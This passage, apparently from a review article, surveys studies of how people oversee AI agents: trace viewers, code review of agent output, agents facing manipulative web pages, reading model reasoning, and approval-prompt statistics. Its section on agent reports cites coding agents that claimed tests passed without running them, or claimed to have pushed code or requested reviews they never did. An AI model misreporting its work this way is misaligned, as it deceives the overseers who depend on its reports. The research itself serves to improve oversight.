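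Half of the participants praised the list of assumptions, which pointed to places where the agent could have chosen differently, and two used it to find errors. The ticks next to the requirements were less trustworthy because the researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. In the Lisbon booking, free cancellation would be among the requirements, where a reviewer would look for it, and it could well have a tick beside it. The consent ledger in the approval experiments also put a short summary next to the decision, but every statement in that summary was true.

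For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

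The paper gives the effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), and they were more confident about the errors they missed (g = 0.85). The published averages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind these effects:

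| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1–7) when they accepted a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence (1–7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

So participants missed the same number of errors with the new interface as with the plain trace. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer correct answers. The speed gain was also smaller over all tasks, at about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

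The change in confidence may matter more than the other two results. With the plain trace, participants were surer when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so double-checking the answers they doubted would have made sense. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88, and the interval for the speed gain includes zero.

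Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They also point out that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

In the second study, six of the 12 participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had the heading of the appetiser section in view but did not scroll down to the recipes. A flowchart of such a run would contain all the steps a reviewer expects, in the right order.

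How much a sensible process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong runs look sensible too. Take some invented figures. An agent is right in 80% of its tasks, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones. The chance that a reasonable-looking run is correct is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

After reading the whole overview, the reviewer should be only two percentage points more confident that the run was correct. Suppose the reviewer instead compares the cancellation terms on the booking page with the request, and that 95% of correct runs pass this check but only 20% of wrong ones do. If the run passes, the chance that it was correct rises from 80% to 95%. The check may also take less time than reading the overview, provided the reviewer knows which one to make.

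An overview of the process is more useful for finding missing steps. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer on a travel site had a child. Participants also became suspicious when the agent took an approach they would not have taken. But they could be too reassured when it took an approach they would have chosen, because the agent could still have carried it out badly.

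Some errors leave no entry in the trace, because the agent never opened the page that would have revealed them. One participant said, "We can only validate by the path they go through". Participants in the second study wanted to see which sources the agent had passed over and what it had searched for but not found. The list of assumptions covers part of this, but reviewers cannot tell from it whether an agent that reports a complete search really made one.

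Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. In the third study, most of them verified things like arithmetic, and several compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors in other parts of the task. In the aquarium task, the sum could be correct and the answer still wrong because one of the prices was a guess. The highlighted path in the earlier maze experiments worked better because the error, a line running through a wall, was the easiest thing to see.

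### Code that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers from opening an agent's work to fixing it. They gave 36 people short Python programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question the agent, so the log was only one possible source of evidence. Six participants called themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

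Each participant did six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

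Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The share was 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The researchers also traced where each review broke down:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
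| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. Most failed reviews failed because the checking was too general. In 23 tasks, participants used checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they saw evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant. The stages are close to the five steps from record to action. Nearly everyone looked, but only 37% completed all the stages.

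Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a defect. They rated their confidence for 43 of the defects they missed, and gave 34 of those (79%) a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they resolved. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on resolved defects and 5.8 on missed ones, though part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defects they found.

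Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. An employer who judged reviewers' attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily reward the less successful reviewers.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it addressed the requirements, and they recognised more of the defects their checks exposed. Their confidence did not change significantly. The higher share of resolved defects is not enough to establish whether participants had become better at telling good code from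 bad or merely more suspicious. One participant said that after failing a task in the first round, they suspected there might be a trap.

A visible failure might have a similar effect for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the older finding that people stop checking automation that works, and suggests that one success may undo the effect of a warning.

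Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin. The second figure comes from six people and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and only modestly more after a recent failure, so most of the contrast comes from the unusually low rate in the group of six.

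### Viewers that reorganise a trace

Other researchers have built viewers that make traces easier to read and tested them on different kinds of task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about what two research agents had done, such as how the agents had spent their time and which files they had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new viewer, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's standard dashboard, though one participant's score of 50% lowered the dashboard average.

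The questions came with guidance on where to find the answers, so the experiment measures how quickly people can look something up when they already know what they want to know. A user with the Lisbon booking might find out much sooner which script the agent ran at step 22, but the participants did not have to answer questions such as whether the agent should have run it.

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns the logs of several cooperating agents into a flowchart and has a language model grade the result of each step. Eight people from the researchers' own organisation used the tool to improve two faulty sets of agents, and they rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found or how long they took.

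Participants liked the flowchart best, although Magentic-UI's reviewers caught the fewest errors with a flowchart. The two flowcharts served somewhat different purposes. A flowchart can help a developer see which of several agents handled a step without helping anyone judge whether the step was right. Participants also valued the automatic grades, and some copied the model's reasons directly into their new instructions for the agents. One called the model's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Wang and colleagues had not yet tested how accurate the grades were, so the study can't show whether this trust was justified.

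*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a viewer of the same name for data-analysis agents and measured how often people produced a sound analysis. Fifteen people directed an agent through tasks such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. Five saw raw logs. Five saw summaries that they could expand layer by layer, with automatic warnings about suspicious steps. The other five used MUSE, which has similar summaries and warnings but also lets users question or revise a step directly from the summary. Each person did two tasks with a limit of 30 minutes. People with raw logs produced a sound analysis in five of ten tasks, while each of the other groups did so in nine of ten.

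Two people in each group described themselves as experts, and they succeeded at every task whatever they saw. The whole difference came from the others:

| | Raw logs | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, self-described experts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Successful tasks, other participants | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average time per task, everyone | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |

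This is a promising sign that a better record helps non-specialists most, but each cell in the second row contains only three people. They also worked on different tasks, sometimes with different underlying models. The warnings came with the summaries, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

Participants succeeded no more often with MUSE's extra controls than with the summaries alone, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant. However, they fixed more of the problems flagged by warnings, an average of 2.8 with MUSE and 0.8 with the summaries alone. They acted mostly on warnings with an obvious remedy, such as testing a model on more than one split of the data. Warnings about how to interpret the data led to only two revisions, although unchecked assumptions about the data's structure were the agents' most frequent mistake. A warning can lead a reviewer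 to the right step, but the reviewer may still lack the subject knowledge to decide what to do.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Reviewers can also watch an agent as it works, which in principle lets them stop a mistake before it has consequences. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), using web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example through a consent box that is already ticked. The 22 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

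Participants watched recordings of the agent rather than a live run. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Unlike users of the real product, they could not take over and correct an action.

Averaged over the 16 page designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. Their avoidance rate rose for ten designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two. But the comparison mixes the agent's contribution with the reviewer's. In an earlier test without human reviewers, Operator had avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 pages by itself, and reviewers had an avoidance rate of at least 91% on each of those. On the other five pages, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so these show better what people added:

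| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% |

People did better at supervising than at doing the task themselves on four of these five pages, but on three of the five they still let the manipulation succeed at least half the time. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, so the differences between designs could easily be due to chance.

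Part of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they had not noticed the manipulation, but it also left the task unfinished. All 16 pages were manipulative, so the experiment could not measure how often cautious reviewers would stop an agent unnecessarily.

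Participants noticed manipulation less often when supervising the agent. They reported none after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." This participant approved the purchase without comparing the product with others. A live view makes it easy to check whether the agent is clicking the right buttons, but it may discourage reviewers from asking whether the agent is on the right page.

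### Taking part during the work or reviewing it later

A more demanding form of oversight has people take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent they built to work this way. PISTA pauses each time it has changed data or formulas or made a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step and displays the formula and cells involved. The user can ask about the step, correct it, or branch off to try an alternative while keeping the original version.

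Sixteen people with Excel experience each did one financial task with PISTA and one with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and left a summary. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analysis. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight depends on people taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, not on better ways of reviewing the finished work.

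Participants using PISTA explained what the agent had done more fully, making an average of 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 without it. They also wrote much shorter corrections (13 words compared with 28), felt more in control and found the agent more helpful. But they completed about the same share of the task requirements, 53% with PISTA and 50% without. They detected only slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), and the software had flagged some of those.

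The comparison also can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of having more information, because PISTA users could see explanations, formulas and affected cells that the other version did not display. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give a second group the same step-by-step record and correction tools after the agent had finished. Participants reported catching errors they would otherwise have missed, but they were comparing PISTA with a bare summary. The experiment therefore shows that people understand more when they get more than a summary, but not whether they need to be present while the agent works.

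Some participants may also have been less careful because of what they saw. One said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues treat the higher trust as a benefit, since it came from inspecting the work. But the work was not clearly better, so the result resembles the third Magentic-UI study, where a richer display made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

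Users have good reason to take part regardless of this experiment's results. A user who immediately corrects a wrong formula in an early step can keep the error from spreading through every later calculation. Users who take part can also stop actions that can't be undone, such as the hotel payment in Lisbon.

If an agent pauses at every important step, users can't leave it running while they do something else and come back to the result, as eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do. If it pauses often, people might also start clicking through its explanations without reading them, and a task of about 15 minutes is too short to show whether this happens. Even during a study about checking an agent's work, only 38% of PISTA's users opened the display of the underlying formulas.

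It probably makes sense for reviewers to take part live only in steps that are hard to reverse or that many later steps depend on, and to review the rest afterwards. But someone has to decide in advance which steps need a live reviewer, and choosing the room at step 19 of the Lisbon booking would have looked routine.

### What samples of this size can detect

The third Magentic-UI study found no difference between the interfaces in the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught, but this result is compatible with a gain or a loss of nearly 30 percentage points, so it does not show that the new interface is useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54%, the figure in the study, to 70% by the usual statistical standard, an experiment would need about 140 independent judgements of wrong answers with each interface. The study had 24 with each, and they were not fully independent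 because each person made several.

Positive results have the same weakness. If Magentic-UI's flowchart and checklist were equally good, a gap as large as 9 against 15 out of 23 would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few participants. In most of these studies, the researchers tested a tool they had built themselves, which gave them a reason to hope for one result. Participants who can tell which tool is new may also rate it generously.

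Most participants were employees of technology firms, programmers, graduate students or colleagues of the researchers, and recruiting more people from these groups would not make the samples more representative. Even the six beginners in the coding experiment, who resolved 17% of the silent defects, could read a simple script, which many people who use agents cannot. The MUSE study included people from education, architecture and botany, but the groups were too small to show how non-specialists in general would do.

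As in most of the simulator and approval experiments, participants knew they were supposed to assess the work, and problems were common. Half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and two thirds of the coding tasks began with a defect.

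## Experiments on reading a model's reasoning and its own reports

In a trace, the software around an agent records each tool call and its result, while the model writes the comments in between and the final report to the user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Lisbon booking, the software recorded that the agent opened the hotel's page, but the model wrote the comment that the hotel meets all the requirements, and could have done so without considering the cancellation terms.

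This text helps a reviewer only if it is understandable and matches what the system did. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately, and evidence that the text meets one doesn't show that it meets the other. For example, a user can understand the comment about the hotel and still be misled by it.

### Guessing which sentence mattered

People tend to read reasoning text as a story in which earlier thoughts lead to later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers correctly identify these links. They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple school maths problems. They then removed single sentences from the reasoning, one at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning clearly changed, the removed sentence had influenced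 it. The researchers had switched off random variation in the models' output, so nothing else could explain the change.

Each test question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The 80 participants, all native English speakers with a university degree, averaged 29% correct over 50 questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%. A technical education, frequent use of AI and more time per question made no detectable difference.

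On 25 questions, half of the total, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only ten of them (40%). Guessing would get at least ten of the 25 right about 7% of the time. So agreement between two reviewers on why a model wrote something is weak evidence that they are right.

One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence gives the length of a sprint. It depended on a filler sentence about going step by step. An earlier sentence that mentions the same length seems a more obvious influence, but removing it did not change the target, presumably because the model could still get the length from the problem.

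This example also shows a limit of the test. Without the filler, the model would write a different next sentence but would probably still reach the same answer. Reviewers usually want to know whether an answer or action is wrong, and they can catch a wrong sum without knowing which sentence led to it. The result matters more when they want to know why an agent acted. If an agent writes that it searched a folder because a form required a passport number, reviewers can't tell from the text alone whether that was the reason.

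Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. The study used only about 25 questions per model, so the gap may partly reflect which questions the researchers happened to select.

### Finding planted errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to a reviewer's. Each of 800 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted error. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

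The last column below is a rough calculation of d′ from the published rates, with flags on sound reasoning as false alarms:

| Reasoning shown | Flagged as containing an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Necessary step omitted | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

To create an omission, the researchers deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. The Lisbon booking shows why this kind of error is hard to notice. Suppose the model had written one of these three versions of its reasoning:

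| Step | Complete | Step omitted | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to pay less than £600 and be able to cancel for free. | The user wants to pay less than £600 and be able to cancel for free. | The user wants to pay less than £600 and be able to cancel for free. |
| 2 | The flight and hotel cost £540. | The flight and hotel cost £540. | The flight and hotel cost £540. |
| 3 | This hotel rate does not allow cancellation. | – | This hotel rate allows free cancellation. |
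| 4 | So the booking does not meet the request. | So the booking meets the request. | So the booking meets the request. |

A reader can find the error in the version with the false statement by comparing step 3 with the hotel's page. In the version with the omission, steps 1 and 2 are both true, so checking each one would only reassure the reader. To find the fault, the reader has to work out that the conclusion requires both a price below £600 and a rate that allows cancellation, and then notice that no step covers cancellation.

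People also often leave out obvious steps, and readers are used to filling them in. A reader of the shortened version may assume that the model checked the cancellation terms without mentioning it. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have seen the omissions as reasonable shortcuts, so the 39% may understate how many people noticed the gap. The researchers also examined explanations that six models had written, with no planted errors. Omissions were again the most common error, although a language model did most of the judging.

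### Agreement with the answer

People who agreed more with the verdict flagged fewer errors (r = −0.29). This correlation can't establish that agreement made them careless, because someone who finds an error has a good reason to disagree. But Park and colleagues also varied the verdict itself, which either matched the accepted answer in their dataset or contradicted it:

| Reasoning shown | Flagged when the verdict matched | Flagged when the verdict contradicted |
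|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Necessary step omitted | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict looked wrong, people flagged all the reasoning more often, including reasoning without a planted error. By the same rough calculation, d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, and also fell for the other two errors. Disagreeing with the verdict therefore seems to have made people more suspicious without helping them tell faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict arguably has a flaw somewhere even if nobody planted one.

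Confident wording had a smaller effect. Participants flagged 50% of explanations with cautious wording such as "might" and 41% of those with confident wording such as "definitely". These averages appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so confident wording may just have made people less willing to flag anything.

Moral judgements are a hard test because readers cannot check them against anything outside the text. But participants had only one explanation to read and were asked directly about errors, a question few users of an agent would get.

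### Reorganising the reasoning

Reasoning texts are often long, which makes errors harder to find. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), study participants called these texts repetitive and poorly structured. Some looked at the initial plan, and others looked at key assumptions or results. Participants also relied on outside checks such as web searches.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool meant to make a model's written reasoning easier to follow. The tool uses a second language model to divide the reasoning into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and to summarise each phase. It shows the phases as nested boxes or along a timeline, and readers can click through to the original sentences. Eighteen people from a university, seven of them from outside computing and engineering, each reviewed one text as nested boxes, one as a timeline and one as plain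 text.

Participants described the model's strategy better with either the boxes or the timeline, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They also found the boxes less demanding and the timeline easier to use than plain text. Their estimates of how much of the reasoning consisted of checking were typically off by 15 percentage points with plain text. The error almost disappeared with the new layouts, but only because the display showed the percentage.

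The new layouts did not help people judge whether the final answer was correct. People judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to solve without the reasoning, so the study had little chance of finding an improvement. People took about the same time with each format. Still, all but one participant preferred one of the new layouts.

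In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps that a reader can check separately. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use, but such ratings do not measure whether it helps them catch more errors.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared ratings with performance. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some solutions contained a planted error, which participants had to locate.

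| Format | People who preferred it overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning chosen by vote from several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
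| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best and had the fewest false alarms. Participants thought errors were easiest to locate when the reasoning was split into a series of smaller problems. They located most errors in that format but also raised the most false alarms.

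Participants preferred the plan to plain reasoning by only two votes. The difference in false alarm rates could easily be chance, because each person judged each format once in this task, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two mistakes in 26 judgments and five in 24. The gap between plain reasoning and the plan in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could use one version to check another, which a reviewer normally can't do.

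The two studies' findings about structure can both be true. Headings and summaries help readers describe what a model was trying to do, as Felder's layouts did. But readers have to check individual steps to find an error, and a plan that looks sensible can reassure them without helping them check, as the flowcharts of Magentic-UI's actions did.

### What agents report and what they did

Even a careful reader can't learn what an agent did from a final report that omits or misstates it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with actions in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, for their own work. For each session, they looked for the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the message, while the surrounding software records the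 log.

On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Much of the reason for this low figure is that the message is far shorter than the log. A typical session had 59 actions and a message with four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfectly accurate message could cover only about 7% of the actions. A language model asked to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The message is therefore a poor substitute for the log, but it isn't necessarily misleading.

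The share of actions left out of the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't treat missing actions in a report as a sign that something went wrong.

Counting actions also ignores their importance. A report could omit 50 routine file searches without harm, but omitting one failed test could mislead the user. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) takes a more useful approach, using questions to compare what a report and the execution record reveal about the task's state.

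Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports lean towards the plan when an agent departs from it. They sorted plans, logs and reports into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log,

where a claim fits if its action type appears in the right order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, and then reports all three steps. The whole report fits the plan and two thirds of it fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A positive number means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

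The index was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and its median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed the plan exactly, but were closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed from it most.

This pattern would be a problem for reviewers, because the report would be least reliable about the process when the process had changed most. But some of the pattern may come from the measures. A log that lacks a common type of action will fit both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both the measured departure and the index. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but this would not remove this effect. They also caution that the index concerns the order and type of actions, so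 it can't establish that an agent misreported an outcome or meant to deceive.

It is still unclear how often reports contain false claims. The researchers had a language model compare claims with the log, and it found no support for 35% of them. They drew no conclusion from this figure because a hand check of 99 of the model's verdicts showed that it was much too lenient. It had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, because one command can change dozens of files without listing them in the log.

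One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. A third claimed to have requested a review of its changes, when it had only inspected existing work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a report can be wrong even when the task succeeds, for instance by misstating a file's contents or giving an incorrect technical explanation. A user who checks only the result would miss such errors. Some earlier figures count only problems that developers raised in conversation with the agent, so they omit false claims that nobody noticed.

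### Separating the record from the commentary

A display should show which parts of a trace the software recorded and which the model wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the final report beside the plan and the log. A claim about an action would link to its log entry, and a claim about an outcome would link to the check that confirmed it. If an agent ran no tests but reported that all of them passed, the display would mark the claim as having no recorded check.

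These links would not reveal an omission, because an omission leaves no claim to link. A checklist of requirements like Magentic-UI's could help if it showed only recorded evidence, because reviewers would notice an empty space next to "free cancellation" much more easily than a missing sentence in the reasoning.

Either display would need software that can match text to evidence. The lenient language model's verdicts on the hand-checked sample suggest that it would wrongly link more than half of the unsupported claims to an action. Such links could give reviewers false confidence, as Magentic-UI's green ticks may have done. The coding-agent study had no participants, so it didn't test whether people would use the links or catch more errors with them.

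There are also good reasons to keep the commentary prominent. A bare list of 59 tool calls is hard for anyone to follow, and a non-specialist may not understand any of it. One of Felder's participants compared the plain reasoning text to a book without chapters. In the earlier MUSE experiment, people who did not call themselves experts did much better with summaries and warnings than with raw logs. Commentary can also reveal a problem directly, such as when an agent writes that it couldn't find a price and will estimate it.

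Reviewers can get this benefit without treating the model's commentary as evidence. A display can use the commentary as headings, styled differently from the recorded entries, and each heading can open to show the actions and results beneath it. In the Lisbon trace, a heading such as "Checking the hotel's conditions" would take the user straight to the page text stored at step 19.

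## Usage records, surveys and interviews on how often people look

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to read a request or open a trace. Evidence of how often they look comes from companies' usage records, from surveys, and from researchers who interview people or watch them work. Most of this evidence concerns programmers who use coding agents.

### What an approval rate of 93% can show

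Anthropic's Claude Code asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post argues that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It doesn't give the period, number of users or counting method behind the 93%.

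The approval rate would be high even if everyone read every request, because most of what a coding agent wants to do is harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. Three very different reviewers could each approve 930 of the 1,000:

| Invented reviewer | Unsafe requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 | 60 | 93% |
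| Reads only commands that look unusual | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Refuses now and then, without regard to safety | about 1 | about 69 | 93% |

A reviewer who refused only the unsafe requests would approve 99% of requests. If unsafe requests are that rare, most of the refusals behind Anthropic's figure had some other purpose, such as stopping an agent that had misunderstood the task.

The 93% figure is therefore equally consistent with careful reading and careless clicking. Other figures from the same records would be more informative, such as how quickly people approve long commands, whether they refuse risky requests more often than routine ones, and whether the same person's approval rate rises over time. Akhawe and Felt used similar timing data in their study of browser warnings.

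The 93% approval rate also depends on which requests produce a prompt. Claude Code users can set rules that always allow certain commands, which removes many routine requests from the count. The remaining requests are then riskier on average, and approving 93% of them would be more worrying than approving 93% of all requests. The rate also excludes people who have switched prompts off altogether, since they make no approval decisions.

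Anthropic's post introduces auto mode, in which an automated classifier makes most approval decisions instead of the user. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had intended, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action with care.

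Whether auto mode makes users safer overall depends on how many of them read carefully, which the 93% figure doesn't show. Participants in the approval experiments stopped fewer unsafe requests than the classifier did, but they judged different requests under different conditions. The post doesn't separate the 52 actions into those that employees refused at the prompt and those that came to light only later. The collection also leaves out any mistakes that nobody noticed.

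### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

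Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop reviewing each action and instead let the agent work, stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

Some of the rise in interruptions may come directly from switching prompts off. A user who sees a prompt can stop an action by refusing it, while a user without prompts has to interrupt. Suppose a new user sees one prompt per turn and, over 100 turns, refuses seven prompts and interrupts five times, for a total of 12 corrections. An experienced user who has switched prompts off interrupts nine times over the same number of turns. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but makes a quarter fewer corrections.

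Turn length also affects how interruption rates compare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a language model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per message in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. These ratings measure task knowledge, whereas the interruption data group users by time spent with the product. If new users' turns were as long as novices' and experienced users' turns as long as experts', new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times.

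Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting a product that asks about everything by default. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, possibly because the agent needed less correction, people watched it less, or both.

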